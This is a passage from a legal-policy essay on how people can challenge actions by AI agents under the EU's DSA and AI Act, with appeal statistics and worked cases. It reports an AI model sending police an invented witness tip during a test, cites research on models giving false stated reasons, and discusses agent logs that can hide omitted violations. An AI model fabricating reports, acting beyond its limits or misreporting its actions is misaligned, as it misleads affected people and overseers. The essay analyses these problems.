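Most customers would have little use for the version numbers or the list of tool calls, but whoever reviews a complaint needs them, because the retailer may have changed its returns policy or replaced the model since the refusal. The retailer could therefore send the customer a short letter and keep the technical details for the reviewer.

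The last field would make the retailer work out, before the customer complains, what it can undo. Husovec draws a similar duty from the DSA's rules on appeals. Because a platform must be able to reverse a decision, it may at first only disable the disputed content, and must keep it until the deadline for an internal appeal has passed. The retailer's equivalent would be to suspend the account before deleting any of its data.

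A retailer could fairly leave out how its fraud score works, since that information might teach dishonest customers how to avoid detection, and the words "reasonably possible" in Article 17(4) leave room for the omission. This concern does not justify withholding the weight and tracking number of a parcel that the customer is supposed to have sent, because a fraudster would already know what was in it.

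### Which step is the decision

A statement of reasons is due by the time the restriction starts. That moment is easy to identify when a platform deletes a post. The retailer's agent opened several records, requested a score, recorded a suspicion, refused a refund, closed an account and sent a message, and it is less obvious which step should trigger a notice.

The duty to give reasons could arise when the model settles on what to do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simple, text-based grid worlds developed sharper preferences between actions around a "commitment point" in their reasoning. This point would be a poor trigger for a legal duty because the researchers found it by probing models in an experiment, and operators have no routine way to do the same. It would also apply before anyone is harmed, since a model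 that has settled on refusing a refund has not yet refused it.

Brandes suggests another test, which is whether anything was left to settle. If a reader could get the answer by looking at the item or mechanically applying an agreed rule, an ordinary event log is enough. By this test, opening the order is an event, while treating a light parcel as evidence of fraud is a decision.

This is a good guide to what a statement should explain, but it is too narrow to determine when the customer should receive one. Suppose an agent refuses a refund because the coat arrived on day 31 of a 30-day return period. Although the rule is clear and the agent applied it mechanically, the customer still needs a statement because the recorded arrival date may be wrong.

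A better trigger for a statement is any step that changes the person's position, such as withholding money, closing an account or recording an accusation. The retailer's agent took three such steps within a minute, so one statement can cover them all. If a run lasts for days, the operator should send a notice with each change, or the customer could be locked out for a week before learning why. Opening a file or calculating a score would not require a separate notice, but the statement should mention either step if the agent relied on the result.

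This approach would also help the seller whose contact address an agent changed by mistake, because a notice sent to the old address would have revealed the error immediately.

Accusations should trigger a notice even if they have no immediate effect. One agent might record suspected fraud in May, and another might rely on that record to refuse a refund in November. If the customer first hears of the suspicion in November, she may no longer have the receipt that would disprove it.

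A duty to give reasons is harder to apply to inaction, because an agent that never answers a refund request takes no step that could trigger the duty. The simplest solution is to set a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal. The operator would then have to give reasons for the refusal, even if the real reason was that the agent had lost track of the request.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

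Suppose the retailer fills in the "rule and reasoning" field by asking the model why it refused the refund. The model will probably produce a fluent answer, but the answer may not match what led to the refusal.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people and still miss what influenced the model. Nobody can observe the whole process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models. A retailer therefore has no generally accepted way to certify that a model's explanation is faithful.

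Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether such reasons affect the model's choice. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions, such as films, each with a short profile. The model chose one and explained why it had rejected another by naming a fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the fact and asked the model to choose again. If the stated reason had mattered, this sentence should have changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

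When Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile, it had a significantly larger effect than the irrelevant sentence in only one of three versions of the experiment. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. The models were small, and choosing a film is very different from deciding a refund, so these figures don't indicate error rates in customer service. But a customer could receive the same kind of false reason, for example that she never supplied a receipt that was in her file.

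A model's explanations can improve without becoming more faithful to what influenced its decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that reasoning may become more plausible as models improve while the real influences stay hidden. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that training brought a model's stated reasons closer to the correct ones, but tests of the model's internal activity suggested that it constructed its explanation while reasoning rather than reading it from an earlier internal state.

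Asking the model again later will not prove that the original reason was true either, even if the retailer gets another refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations for the same input.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts may be more informative. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's forced choice followed the inserted text, so written reasoning can influence what an agent does, at least in their grid worlds. This reasoning is worth keeping in the action trace as evidence, though it may omit something that affected the result.

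Brandes describes a 2020 administrative law ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that a government agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. If the retailer followed this rule, it would have to commit to a reason when its agent refused the refund. During an appeal, it could add detail about the parcel's weight, but it could not switch to arguing that the coat came back too late.

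### Justifications and independent records

An appeal may not require a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Brandes distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. In the coat case, an explanation would describe how the model combined the weight, the returns and the fraud score. The justification is that the terms allow a refusal when an item does not come back, and that the weight shows the coat did not.

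A reviewer can test the justification without examining the model by checking whether the contract contains that term, whether the warehouse entry is accurate, and whether the entry concerns the customer's parcel. Once the reviewer finds that the tracking numbers differ, the refusal has no basis, whatever happened inside the model. People also give incomplete accounts of their motives, and appeals against human decisions work in much the same way.

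But the reviewer needs trustworthy records. Brandes wrote a false record that passed every automatic check and read convincingly. Only comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written could expose it. Brandes also wrote a truthful record of a wrong decision. That record passed the checks too, but a careful reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

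Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examine which records can show whether an agent followed a policy. Combined with the needs of a customer's appeal, their analysis suggests that an action trace should contain:

- the agent's instructions and the version of the policy in force
- the versions of the model and its tools
- every tool call, with its time and exact details, such as the amount, account or recipient
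- the result of each call, with numbers that identify the underlying records
- the authority for each action, including what exactly a person approved, if anyone did

The last item is stricter than it may sound. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent emails a document to a journalist after somebody clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The agent's log records the click, but the company's separate permission system has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that someone used an account, not that a person with authority approved this email.

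A digital signature can help show that nobody altered a log entry, but not that the agent recorded everything it did. Zhao and colleagues prove that records written only by the agent and the team running it cannot establish that every action complied with a policy, because the same records could exist if the agent had left out a violation. They also cite an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

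Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a second record that the agent cannot control. Records from an email server or a permission system run by another team could be enough for an internal audit. But in a dispute with a customer, the whole company is an interested party, so a record from the courier or payment provider would be more convincing. The customer also has the easier task, because she needs to disprove only one essential fact, while the retailer would need complete records to show that its agent always followed the rules.

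Operators might not keep such records unless the law requires them to. Zhao and colleagues note that the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, but the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute. Those duties will cover many recruitment systems but usually not a shop's refund agent.

When independent records are available, a justification is enough for most disputes in which a clear rule depends on a checkable fact. It is less satisfactory when the operator has discretion. For example, the retailer's terms say that it *may* close an account for fraud, so a reviewer who confirms the fraud still does not know why this customer lost her account when others received a warning.

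Discrimination is the most serious case. Suppose the parcel really was too light, but the agent accepts light parcels from most customers and refuses refunds mainly to people with foreign surnames. The stated reason would be true and match every record, but the surname would have determined who lost money. Even a perfect statement of reasons for one refusal would not reveal this, so a reviewer would have to compare many customers' cases or test the agent with different names.

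## Who must be told and who may complain

A statement of reasons helps only a person who receives it. The coat customer has an order number, an account and the retailer's name. But the man the landlord's agent mistook for someone else has never dealt with the landlord, and the DSA does not require anyone to tell him about the report.

### Who can use the platform procedure

Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA give "recipients of the service" the right to complain. These are the people and organisations that use the service, whether they publish on it or only read it. Anyone who has reported information as illegal in a notice under Article 16 may also complain. Submitting a notice requires neither an account nor a personal stake, so a coat manufacturer can report a counterfeit and a passer-by can report a threat against a stranger.

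An outsider can enter the procedure by reporting material. The company must confirm that it received the report, decide what to do and tell the person who sent it the result. If the company is an online platform and leaves the material up, that person can appeal and go to a settlement body, as an author can when the platform takes a post down.

Someone mentioned in a post has no such rights until they report it. Suppose a post in a neighbourhood group falsely accuses a man of theft. The platform doesn't have to tell him when the post appears, when it deletes the post after a neighbour reports it, or when it restores the post after the author appeals. To gain these rights, he has to find the post and report it himself.

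A person can usually complain about a post on a platform because the post is public, it has a web address he can quote, and he can see which service it is on. The platform normally has contact details for the author and for anyone who reports the post, so it can write to both.

People affected by an agent's email, report or booking often cannot find it. The landlord's agent, for example, sends its report to a closed register. When a bank later turns the man down, he may learn that the register holds an entry about him, but not that an AI agent wrote it or on whose behalf. Article 16 would not help him, because it requires a notice to give the exact electronic location of the material, and he has never seen the entry.

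### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in the United States in 2026 shows how long such an action can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

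Anthropic had given Claude the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude landed on a page with a tip form about a murder. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The message ended by asking the police to get in touch, as a human witness might.

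The dates below come from ABC News, Anthropic's report and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew about the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | Apparently nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers what Claude did | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police, who find the tip in their records, marked as spam | Anthropic and the police |
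| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report without naming the organisations affected | The public, but not which police department it was |
| By 10 October | The press reports a statement by the Philadelphia police | The public, but not which murder it was |

The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable. The tip came 81 days before the call to the police, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic had a record of what Claude had done but had not spotted the problem, while the police had the tip but no apparent reason to connect it with Anthropic.

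Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That is plausible in this case, since the tip never reached the homicide investigators. But Anthropic could not have counted on the tip going to spam, and ABC News reports that officials did not explain why it did. If the tip had reached a detective, officers might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned people who lived on that street.

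Those residents would have had no way to complain, because they would not have known that the tip existed. The victim's family still cannot tell that the tip concerned their case, because the police did not disclose which murder it was. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. So the organisation that received the tip eventually got an explanation, but there was no procedure for anyone else.

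The case is a poor guide to how often agents make false reports, because it came from a company's internal test, not from a business using an agent. Responsibility was also unusually easy to assign, because the same company built the model, deployed it, wrote its instructions and reported the mistake. A landlord using software bought from another company may have nobody reviewing what the agent did.

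Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Businesses that use agents to send emails and make bookings cannot do the same, because their agents have to reach other people's systems to be useful.

### What developers publish about complaints

Public information about agents explains what they can do far better than how to challenge their actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they checked which parts of the software and procedures surrounding the agent a reader could clearly see.

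| What the document might show | Clearly visible in (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Tool mediation: how the agent gets access to tools and uses them | 40 |
| Monitoring traces: records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Checkpoints: where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Independent validation: a check by something other than the agent | 4 |
| Recovery: how to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
| Contestability: how to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 |

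These figures measure only publicly visible controls. A retailer may have a complaints department that no document in the sample mentions. Shi and DiFranzo also favoured documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the sample does not represent agents in general. A research paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, which probably explains part of the gap.

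Publishing the complaints procedure still matters a great deal to a stranger. A customer who cannot find the complaints page can reply to the order confirmation or ring the shop. The man on the fraud register has no such contact, so a procedure that the landlord's software supplier describes only to its clients is of no use to him. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out that an operator can have a complete technical trace of an action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference for it and no way to correct it.

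They suggest that, instead of the full trace, such a person may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to have the action corrected. The operator would also avoid giving a stranger its other customers' data.

### Who should answer for the agent

The responsible organisation is hard to identify when several companies contributed to an agent's action. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately. But most of the duties it gives these companies concern the product's safety and documentation, not which company an injured third party should contact.

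Suppose a customer asks a travel agency's AI agent by chat to cancel "our trip", and the agent also cancels the ticket of a colleague who still wants to fly. The customer's instruction was careless, and the agency let its agent cancel a passenger's ticket without asking that passenger. The company that built the agent may have left out a check for bookings with several travellers, and the model, which came from another company, may have misread the request. The colleague finds out at the airport and cannot tell which of these failures mattered most.

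Each party also has a reason to say that another is responsible. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. They list denying responsibility as one of six ways organisations responded, and find that the outcome depends partly on whether people can attribute the harm to someone. The cases were well documented and often prominent, so they do not show how common such denials are in ordinary disputes. They advise people who want to challenge AI systems to work out early which companies supplied what, which is more realistic for a campaign group or a trade union than for a passenger who has missed a flight.

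*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early ruling on a company's chatbot, rejected one version of this denial. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It said that a customer could buy a ticket first and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

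The ruling supports holding a business responsible for software that deals with people in its name. But it does not bind courts in the EU, or even other tribunals in Canada, and it does not resolve much of the harder problem. Moffatt knew which company ran the chatbot and had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal's finding of negligent misrepresentation depended on the airline's duty of care to Moffatt as a customer and on Moffatt's reliance on the wrong information. The man on the fraud register, by contrast, was not anyone's customer and had not relied on anything the landlord's agent said.

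The operator should be the first to answer complaints. It decided what the agent may do, benefits from the agent's work and can usually obtain the action trace. In the travel example, the agency can also contact the airline immediately, whereas the model provider may not know the booking exists. If the software was at fault, the agency can pursue its suppliers under their contracts after it has dealt with the passenger.

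Small businesses could object that this makes them responsible for models they cannot inspect, but answering a complaint would not make them liable for every loss. The agency would have to investigate the cancellation, explain it and correct what it can. Who pays could still depend on who was at fault, and a customer who deliberately tricked the agent into cancelling a rival's ticket should have to pay.

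The rule works less well when a private person uses an AI assistant to deal with strangers. That person is then the operator, but has no complaints department and may be impossible to find. The company that supplies the assistant is easier to reach and usually has the user's contact details. It could relay the complaint and the answer, much as a platform does between the author of a post and the person who reports it. It should have to step in only if the user does not respond or the agent is still causing harm.

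### Linking an agent to its operator

None of this helps if the person harmed cannot find out who the operator is. One solution would be for the agent to attach an identifier to everything it sends or submits to outsiders. The operator would register with the agent's supplier or an independent registry and receive a code. Each email, form or booking would then carry that code and a number for the particular action. Anyone with both could look up where to complain, and the operator could use the action number to find the relevant records. A digital signature would make it harder for an impostor to use another operator's code.

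The action number is as important as the operator's name. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people may lack the reference they need to challenge an action, even when a company's policy allows the challenge. A large travel agency that receives the message "your AI cancelled my flight" may have thousands of cancellations to search.

Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires that people dealing directly with an AI system can tell that it is one. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to agents that serve customers or write to sales prospects. Someone who receives an email from such an agent would learn that no human wrote it, but the article does not require the email to name an operator or give a reference number.

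The DSA has a closer model in Article 30, which deals with traders on online marketplaces. Before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account and identification, and make reasonable efforts to check that they are reliable. The marketplace shows shoppers the trader's name and contact details, but not the payment account or identification. A supplier of agents could run similar checks on its business customers and publish only what a complainant needs.

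An identifier would probably have made little difference in Philadelphia. The form would have needed a field for it, and someone would have had to read a message that had gone to spam. It could still have helped if the police's system had recognised tips from AI agents and set them aside for a quick query to the operator. Anthropic might then have learned of the problem within days instead of ten weeks later.

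Two gaps would also remain even with better technology. First, people who want their agents to deceive will remove the identifier or use software that never had one. Second, the identifier goes to whoever receives the message, who is often not the person harmed. The fraud register would receive the identifier of the agent that reported the man, but he would learn it only if the register kept it and gave it to him.

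Identifying the operator correctly may not help if EU law cannot be enforced against it. Pi and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that did not comply with European data protection fines and had no establishment or assets in the EU. The DSA requires foreign intermediaries to appoint a legal representative in a member state. Requiring this of every foreign shop with an agent would be excessive, but a supplier that offers agents to customers in the EU could reasonably have to appoint one.

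### The privacy cost

Identifying an agent's operator is fairly harmless when the operator is a business, since customers normally have a right to know whom they are dealing with. It is much more intrusive when the operator is a private person. Someone might use an assistant to ask a clinic about an abortion, look for a refuge from a violent partner or report an employer's safety violations. If the assistant attached the same code to every message, the recipients could compare records and piece together much of that person's life.

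Police tip lines are an especially difficult case. Many accept anonymous information because witnesses may be afraid, and a rule requiring every agent to identify its user would remove that protection from people who need help writing, such as those who do not speak the local language. But exempting tip lines completely would leave out the kind of action that Claude took in Philadelphia.

Separating the code from the name would be better. A private person's assistant could use a different code for each recipient, so that a clinic and an employer could not match their codes. The supplier would keep the list linking the codes to the account. It could forward a complaint without revealing who the user was, and would disclose the name only if the law required it. A message to an anonymous tip line could say that an AI agent had sent it and include a code that let the police ask a question through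 the supplier.

This still creates a privacy risk, because the supplier would hold a detailed record of whom its users had contacted. Hackers, divorce lawyers and governments would all have reasons to want it. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. The supplier should therefore delete the link after a fixed period. One starting point is Article 30 of the DSA, which requires marketplaces to delete traders' details six months after the contract ends. Six months from the action would be too short for a false entry on a fraud register, which may come to light only years later. For accusations, the supplier could instead keep the link for as long as the recipient keeps the accusation on file.

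On balance, a duty to identify the operator is justified for businesses and public bodies. For private users, it is justified only in the pseudonymous form, and mainly when the agent accuses someone, changes their bookings or spends money. An assistant that asks a restaurant about its opening hours does not need to leave a permanent record.

### A notice procedure for strangers

People can use identifiers to find out where to complain, but identifiers do not oblige anyone to reply. Article 16 of the DSA could, with the changes below, require a reply.

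| Element | Article 16 DSA | Version for agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Anyone the action names or directly affects, and whoever received it |
| What they may report | Specific information they consider illegal | A specific action they consider unlawful, factually wrong or outside the agent's mandate |
| How they locate it | The exact electronic location, such as a web address, where necessary | The action number or, without one, a copy of the message or its date and recipient |
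| Who they are | Name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse | The same, with proof of identity if the answer would disclose personal data |
| What they declare | That they believe in good faith that the report is accurate and complete | The same |
| What they receive | Confirmation, a timely decision and information about redress | The same, within a fixed number of days |

The most important rule to borrow is that a person without an account on a platform can gain the right to a decision and an appeal by sending a notice. The passenger whose ticket the agency's AI agent cancelled could gain the same rights against the agency, even without having been its customer.

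Opening the procedure to everybody, as Article 16 does, would be a mistake for AI agents. Anyone can already read a public post, so a stranger's report about it reveals nothing new. But an agent's emails and bookings are mostly private, and a jealous former partner could use notices to find out where somebody was travelling. Limiting the right to recipients and people directly affected would reduce this risk. In the Philadelphia case, the right would cover the police and probably anyone they questioned because of the tip. The victim's family is harder to decide on, but a false lead in a relative's murder case seems to affect them directly enough.

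Operators would also lack one incentive that hosting services have to take notices seriously. Under the DSA, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about. A sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge, and it may lose its protection if it then does nothing. An operator has no comparable protection to lose when its own agent sends a false report. The law would need to create another incentive, such as a fine for ignoring notices or a rule that treats the disputed report as unconfirmed until the operator answers.

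Some people would misuse the procedure. A tenant who had committed fraud could send repeated notices to get an accurate entry withdrawn. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Operators could do the same, though a small landlord who receives a single dishonest notice will still have to spend time on it. The operator should also be able to keep a report in place while checking it, as long as it tells the recipient that somebody disputes the report.

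But people can submit a notice only if they know that something happened. So when an agent's action accuses or excludes someone, the operator should have to tell that person without waiting for a complaint, if it has or can easily get their contact details. The landlord's agent had an address for the prospective tenant but perhaps none for the other man of the same name. If it had none, the duty should pass to the fraud register, which must be able to tell the two men apart for its entries to be useful.

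The duty to notify must have exceptions. Nobody should have to warn a suspect about a genuine report to the police, and an employee who uses an agent to report a violent manager needs protection from that manager. When such a report turns out to be false, the operator should at least have to tell the organisation that received it, as Anthropic did. That organisation can then decide whom else to inform.

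With these changes, the man on the fraud register would have a workable way to challenge his entry. The register would write to him when it added the entry, and would include the code and action number that came with the report. He would send the landlord a notice pointing out that his date of birth differed from the tenant's, and the landlord would have to answer and correct the report. This all depends on the register keeping the code and writing to him. Otherwise, he will still find out from the bank, and he won't know where to send his notice even though the landlord has a complaints procedure.

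## Internal appeals and human review

If the marketplace includes the tracking number in its statement of reasons, the clothing shop can see that the light parcel was not its own. The shop can then tell the marketplace, and Article 20 of the DSA governs how the marketplace handles the complaint.

### Article 20 step by step

The shop has at least six months to appeal, starting on the day the marketplace informs it of the removal. Husovec notes that users can appeal even if they never received a statement of reasons. The main exception is when a national authority ordered the removal under Article 9, in which case the user generally has to challenge the order itself.

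The free electronic system must be easy to use and help people submit precise complaints backed by evidence. A form with only an "I disagree" button would not meet this requirement, because the shop could not enter the tracking number.

The marketplace must handle the complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, though Article 20 sets no fixed deadline. Husovec describes this as a full review, which can correct a failure to act or a measure that was too severe. The shop could therefore argue both that it sent the coat and that a warning would have been enough even if one parcel had been too light.

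The marketplace must reverse unfounded decisions, so it cannot keep the listing down as a precaution once it accepts that the parcel belonged to somebody else. Husovec expects the reasoned reply to contain much the same information as a statement of reasons and at least to respond properly to the user's objections. "We have reviewed your case and confirmed our decision" would not be enough, because it ignores the tracking number.

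Most of this would suit an agent's decision with little change. The six-month period should not start until the customer knows about the accusation, and appeals over refunds need a fixed deadline for the reply, since "timely" gives a customer little to rely on. Offering appeals would also have to be compulsory. Husovec expects some small platforms to offer them voluntarily as users come to expect them, but points out that these platforms cannot be fined for running them badly. A retailer's complaints department is in a similar position under the DSA.

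### What "appropriately qualified staff" leaves open

Article 20(6) requires supervision by "appropriately qualified" staff and rules out purely automated decisions, but it applies only to the appeal. A person therefore has to become involved only if the shop complains.

It is less clear how involved that person must be. On a loose reading, a manager could supervise an AI system that answers thousands of complaints a day and check a few, while a strict reading requires a person to consider each complaint. The strict reading is better, because if nobody looked at the shop's complaint, the marketplace decided it solely by automated means, however closely a manager watched the system as a whole. EFF, an American digital rights group, goes further and recommends that human moderators decide appeals themselves.

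The article does not define the qualifications either, although Husovec thinks future codes of conduct may do so. The qualifications must depend on the dispute. Someone reviewing a post in Maltese has to read Maltese, and someone reviewing the shop's listing has to understand courier records. A reviewer of an agent's decision would also need to understand an action trace.

Training helps little if reviewers see only the agent's summary, have two minutes for each case or need a manager's permission to pay a refund. Article 20 mentions none of these conditions. A rule for agents should require that reviewers have access to the original records and the authority to reverse every measure the agent took.

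Even a well-equipped reviewer works for the company. Husovec argues that a firm cannot interpret its own rules impartially when it has an interest in the outcome. An internal appeal is therefore best seen as a quick way to correct mistakes that the company has no strong reason to defend, such as a mixed-up parcel.

### Meta's appeal form

Facebook and Instagram show how a platform can offer an appeal that gives the reviewer almost nothing new to consider. The European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that Meta, which owns both services, appeared not to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that users apparently could not explain their appeals or provide supporting evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial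 improvements"), gives the example of people who could not attach a document to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

The Commission reported on 30 November 2026, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that it had made Meta's commitments legally binding and given the company four months to carry them out. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and will let them attach up to three files.

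This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee that anyone will read the files. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of the task it will automate. She also wants clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her group documented more than 360 reports from EU countries in 2026, and she says account holders described their attempts at redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. People whose appeals succeeded have less reason to contact a campaign group, so these reports cannot show how often appeals fail.

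Users also need to know what to disprove. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) ("At the mercy of Meta's whims"), Ströbele Romero describes account suspensions for which Meta gave no clear reason. A text box is little help to users who don't know why they were suspended. The coat customer would need the retailer to give her the tracking number and a way to upload her posting receipt.

### How often appeals succeed

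The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, by February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply. The platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

A blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. They reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints, at least in part. The rate varied enormously between services:

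| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The total excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. The platforms also define a complaint differently, so the table can't be used to rank them.

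The post calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". That is misleading, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 listings, 50 of them by mistake. Twenty of the 50 wronged sellers appeal, as do 30 of the other 950. If the marketplace decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 20 of the 50 appealed removals, or 40%, although only 5% of all its removals were mistakes. If its reviewers spot only five of the 20 mistakes, the reversal rate falls to 10%, and the marketplace looks more accurate.

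A platform can reverse a decision that was right when it was made. For example, a marketplace might rightly remove the listing for a toy that lacks a safety certificate, then restore it when the seller uploads one. This could explain some of the very high reversal rates at marketplaces, though the figures don't show how much. Some complaints come from people who reported a post that the platform left up, and in those cases a reversal means removing the post.

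YouTube's low rate is just as hard to interpret. Its first decisions may be unusually accurate, its reviewers unusually strict, or many of its appeals hopeless. In the same six months, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints. That fits the last explanation, but YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded.

The figures show that appeals change many decisions that would otherwise have stood. To estimate its error rate, a company would have to take a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed, and give them to reviewers who did not know the original result.

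### Appeals against bans by AI companies

Anthropic publishes similar figures for its Claude models. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of the appeals therefore succeeded, equivalent to about 0.4% of the bans.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page by No AI Lockout, quotes the company's figures of 52,000 appeals filed in that period and 1,700 successful, or about 3%. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) recorded 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, when about 4% of appeals succeeded.

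Between the last two periods, bans grew almost eightfold and the share of successful appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The figures fit either explanation. The 0.4% figure also does not measure the rate of wrongful bans. If most of the banned accounts belonged to spammers who never appeal, the error rate among ordinary users could be much higher.

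AI is heavily involved before any appeal begins. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company detects violations of its usage policy with "classifiers", which are Claude models with special instructions or training. Banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form, and the Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Some banned users can still export their data, which limits the harm of a mistaken ban.

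OpenAI is less specific about which decisions users can appeal. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, custom GPTs and several other services. The letter accepts that Article 20 lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions", but does not list them. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions of the service, so its totals would not be comparable with Anthropic's bans. Its official contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, although it also lists a telephone number. Someone who loses an account because an AI system misread a prompt may therefore first have to explain the mistake to another AI system.

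### What a reviewer would check

An agent can follow its operator's standards and still treat an honest customer unfairly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains why with a simple model. In the model, a decision-maker wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a customer kept the coat. It estimates the probability from the data it has and acts if the estimate is above a threshold.

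Suppose the retailer sets the threshold at 90%. Even if the agent's estimates were perfect, up to one in ten of the customers it refused would be honest. The retailer has accepted that risk, but an honest customer can appeal to show that she was wrongly refused.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It is "normatively" contestable if it misjudges what happened, for example because the customer did return the coat. It is "epistemically" contestable if correct data and a correct estimate would have led to a different result. They identify three kinds of evidence that should change a decision-maker's mind: false information about the person, overlooked information that outweighs the rest, and disagreement between models that are equally well supported.

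They also show that common techniques for explaining a model are weak grounds for an appeal. One technique finds a small change in the data that would have changed the result. At best, this shows that the model gets some similar case wrong, which does not prove a mistake in this one. The reviewer of a refund should therefore start with the records.

In the coat case, the reviewer would check the warehouse entry itself rather than the agent's account of it. Mismatched tracking numbers would show that the agent used false information. If the customer's receipt also gives the parcel's weight at the post office, the agent overlooked evidence stronger than the evidence it relied on.

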